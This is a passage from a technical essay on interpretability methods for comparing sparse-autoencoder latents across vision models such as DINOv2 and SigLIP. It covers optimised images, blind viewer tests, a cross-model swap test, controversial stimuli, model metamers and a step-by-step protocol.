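Images made with the same regulariser always have something in common, so a likeness between DINOv2's and SigLIP's images for latent *k* counts as evidence only if DINOv2's image resembles SigLIP's image for *k* more than it resembles SigLIP's images for other latents. We could test this by showing a viewer DINOv2's image for "curves" and four SigLIP images, one for "curves" and three for unmatched latents, and asking which is the closest match. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

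The strength of the evidence depends heavily on which unmatched latents are chosen. A viewer may be able to tell curves from keypads by a vague impression of texture, but has to make out the shape to tell curves from crosses.

Unmatched latents also help us interpret differences. If DINOv2's images had larger patterns for almost every latent, we wouldn't learn anything specific about its version of "curves" from seeing larger patterns there too. The larger patterns might come from a general property of the model or from the way the search works on it.

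To check whether a likeness depends on the regulariser, we could repeat the searches with a different one, such as the older Fourier method in place of MACO. VITAL would be a poor choice because it takes content from photographs.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) optimised images to match the activations that photographs produce in AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, with and without a smoothness regulariser. Their 20 participants recognised the objects significantly more often with the regulariser, although the network was the same. Even then, the images were much harder to recognise than photographs. If coordinated images are recognisable in all three models, the regulariser is probably part of the reason.

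### Viewers who don't know which model made the image

Feather and colleagues always looked at examples informally before running an experiment. They could see the largest effects that way, but natural images vary so much that they couldn't predict the results with certainty. They call controlled experiments essential.

Viewers should see coordinated images in random order, without the names of the models or the feature, and without the natural exemplars beside them. Someone who has just looked at photographs of brown grass will more easily see grass in a brown texture. The experimenters should also write their questions in advance, such as which of two images contains the larger curves.

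The form of a question can also suggest an answer. If we only asked viewers whether they could see a bird, they might find one in any cluttered image. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) asked participants to rate, from 0% to 100%, how likely it was that an image contained each of ten categories. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so participants could report several objects or none. For "brown grass", we could similarly ask viewers to rate grass, birds, fur and some things that nobody expects to be there.

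These controls guard against false findings, but we also want to know whether coordinated images can reveal a known difference. Kondapaneni and colleagues created one to test their own method. They added an artificial pattern, 20 by 20 pixels, to photographs of birds, then trained one ResNet-18 to use the pattern and another to ignore it. If we couldn't distinguish these two networks using optimised images, we would have little reason to trust the images to reveal subtler differences.

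### The swap test

The swap test scores each image on a model it was not optimised for. We optimise an image for latent *k* in model A, run model B on it and record B's value for latent *k*. We then repeat this with A and B swapped. Three models give six swapped scores per latent.

For the two-pixel models from earlier (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ for A and x₁ for B), each model's best image scores 1 on that model and 0.6 on the other. Two identical models would score 1 on each other's images, and two models that had no pixels in common would score 0.

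Real latents aren't on a common scale, so we can't compare the raw scores. Suppose model B's response is 3x₁, and that the 100 photographs that activate each model most give average responses of 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B. Dividing each score by its model's average for photographs gives:

| Image | Raw score on A | Raw score on B | Scaled score on A | Scaled score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's image, (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
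| B's image, (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |

In the scaled scores, each image excites its own model twice as much as the strongest photographs do, and the other model 1.2 times as much. From the raw scores alone, A's image would seem to excite B more than it excites A.

We could divide by the score of each model's own optimised image instead, but the result would depend on how well the search worked. If B's search stopped early, at a response of 2 rather than 3, A's image would seem to reach 90% of B's maximum when the true figure is 60%. Photographs avoid this problem if the collection contains good examples of the feature.

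Before scoring a swapped image, we have to resize it and adjust its pixel values for the other model. We should also use the same rule for combining patches throughout, and record both the raw score and the value after TopK.

A scaled score of 1.2 can only be interpreted against a baseline. If A's images for unmatched latents averaged 0.1 on B's latent *k*, a score of 1.2 would be strong evidence that A's image for *k* contains something B's latent responds to. If they averaged 1.1, almost any MACO image would score about as high.

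A disagreement between the two directions can also be informative. Suppose DINOv2's latent responds to the amount of grass, *g*, and SigLIP's to *g* + *b*/2, where *b* is the amount of bird. SigLIP's best image contains both grass and birds, and it activates DINOv2's latent as much as any image can. DINOv2's image might be a plain lawn, which gives SigLIP's latent 1 out of a possible 1.5. Results like these would suggest that SigLIP's latent responds to something extra, which we could look for in its image.

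### When a texture fools both models

A high swapped score can also be misleading. Let *g*, *c* and *n* be the shares of a picture covered by grass, by cars and by a fine texture that never occurs in photographs. Suppose DINOv2's latent responds with *g* + 2*n* and SigLIP's with *c* + 2*n*. Both latents respond most to an image of pure texture, which scores 2 on each model, while no photograph scores above 1. The swap test gives a perfect result, although in photographs one latent responds to grass and the other to cars.

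Adversarial patterns often transfer between models, and *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) uses this transfer to measure how similar 69 architectures are. Changing the random initialisation or the training settings affected the measure less than changing the architecture. DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT are all vision transformers, so a texture might transfer between them more easily than to a convolutional network.

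We can catch this mistake with photographs. In the example, the two latents would almost never co-fire, which would show that they are a bad match despite their swapped scores. If the co-fire proportion is also high, a texture that fools both models is a less serious problem, because the photographs give separate evidence that the latents respond to similar things.

### Searching for images on which models disagree

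Preferred images reveal a disagreement only if it happens to affect them. Golan and colleagues searched for disagreements directly. For two classifiers, A and B, and two classes, such as the digits 7 and 3, they looked for an image x with a high value of

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. If the four terms are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.85, the score is 0.8. The search started from noise, and Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. They call them controversial stimuli.

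They then asked people what the images showed. Since the models disagree about every controversial image, people's answers must count against at least one model.

- For handwritten digits, they compared nine models. Thirty people judged 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of models, along with 100 ordinary digits.
- For small photographs of ten kinds of object, they compared seven models and ran the experiment twice. Each time, 30 people judged 420 controversial images and 60 photographs.

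When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images were mostly meaningless to people, which is evidence against both as models of human judgement. The models that best predicted people's judgements had learned what the images tend to look like as well as how to label them. Still, no model predicted a participant's judgements as well as the average of the other participants did.

The best model for digits overall did worse than the ordinary classifiers on ordinary images, so testing on those images alone would have given a different ranking. The images designed to cause disagreement therefore tested something that the usual test images did not.

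For a shared latent, we could raise the response in one model while holding it fixed in the other. This is closer to maximum differentiation competition, an older method that Golan and colleagues cite, which uses a single number per model. In the two-pixel example, maximising A's response while holding B's at 0 gives the image (0, 1), where A's response is 0.8. This image isolates the second pixel, which only A uses.

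A search like this on DINOv2 and SigLIP could easily end in an adversarial texture, so finding a disagreement wouldn't prove much by itself. It would be more useful to start from a photograph that activates the latent in both models, limit how much the search can change it, and ask viewers what changed.

### Model metamers and what a model ignores

Two models can agree on what excites a latent and still differ in what they ignore. Feather and colleagues tested this for whole layers with model metamers. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a particular photograph in a chosen layer of a model. They made and tested the metamers as follows:

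1. They recorded a photograph's activations in the chosen layer.
2. They started from noise and changed the image by gradient descent until its activations matched.
3. They accepted the image only if the match was much closer than for random pairs of training images and the model put it in the same class as the photograph.
4. They asked people to sort the accepted images into 16 categories, and tested whether other models recognised them.

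Two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, tested ten networks trained with labels or on larger datasets. People recognised the metamers less often when the matched layer was deeper, and did little better than chance (about 6%) for the last layers. The network used to produce a metamer still recognised it about as well as a photograph. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, which is also how DINOv2 was trained.

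Other networks also mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues conclude that each model is insensitive to some differences that affect recognition by other models and people. Adversarial training made a network's metamers more recognisable to both.

In the two-pixel example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.5) are metamers for model B, which responds to both with 0.6. Model A responds to them with 1 and −0.04. A similar test for a USAE latent would start from a photograph that produces an ordinary response rather than a maximal one, then find a different image that gives the latent the same value at every patch in one model. The latent's values in the other model would then show whether that model's version of the latent ignores the same changes.

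The metamer results also suggest caution about low swapped scores. An image optimised for DINOv2 may contain clutter that has no effect on the latent in DINOv2 but suppresses the one in SigLIP. The swapped score would then be low even if both latents responded to the same thing in photographs.

### Inverted representations

Things that occur together in photographs can also hide a difference between two models. *a better index of similarity*, an article on Haydn Jones's website, gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. The two detectors agree on photographs of whole cats.

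Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used optimised images to separate such features. They changed a photograph of one class, such as a toucan, until the network's activations in the layer before the output matched those for a photograph of another class, such as a cat. With the tail network, this should produce a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear network wouldn't respond to that image, which would reveal the difference.

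Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers' activations are over a set of images. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences in scale or the order of the units. The average similarity was 0.67 on photographs but "quite low", in the article's words, on the inverted images. Similarity rose when the models were trained to resist adversarial changes, even between different architectures. Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of measure and also found more similarity after adversarial training.

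Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and three datasets. They compared every pair of models twice, once on each model's inverted images, which makes theirs the closest of these studies to the swap test. As adversarial training got stronger, the models' activations and predictions became more alike on inverted images, but their predictions agreed less often on ordinary photographs.

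Much of the disagreement seems to come from the final classification layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a newly trained one in the most robust ImageNet models, agreement almost always rose above that of the original models.

They also found that ordinary models' inverted images look extremely similar to the starting photograph. An image that looks like a toucan to us can produce the activations of a cat, so we can't judge by eye what the other model should respond to. Only the robust models' images clearly contained parts of the target. In one example, two robust models added a fish's fins and texture but not its dark background.

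Inverted images match the activations of an entire layer at the levels an ordinary photograph produces, whereas a preferred image pushes one latent to an extreme. For "brown grass", we could combine the two approaches by starting from photographs without grass and raising DINOv2's latent only to its usual value for grass. SigLIP's response to the changed photographs would then be a swapped score at an ordinary level of activation.

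### A protocol for coordinated images

The controls fit into a sequence in which each step supports a stronger claim, provided that the earlier steps gave good results:

| Step | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the latents and write down the questions before making any images. Measure each latent's co-fire proportion on photographs. | The latent is active at many of the same patches in each model. |
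| 2. Make at least five images per latent and model, with two regularisers and equal input sizes and patch grids where possible. Compare each image's response in its own model with the response to photographs. | The images show something that strongly activates the latent in their own model. |
| 3. Compare the images between models, between seeds and with images for unmatched latents. | The likeness or difference is larger than the search and the regulariser usually produce. |
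| 4. Ask viewers who don't know the models or the feature. | People can see the likeness or difference without knowing what to look for. |
| 5. Run the swap test, with unmatched latents as a baseline. | What activates the latent in one model also activates it in the other, or fails to. |
| 6. Change the suspected cause in new photographs, for example by removing the birds or resizing the curves, and run every model on them. | The models respond in the same way, or differently, to that property of photographs. |
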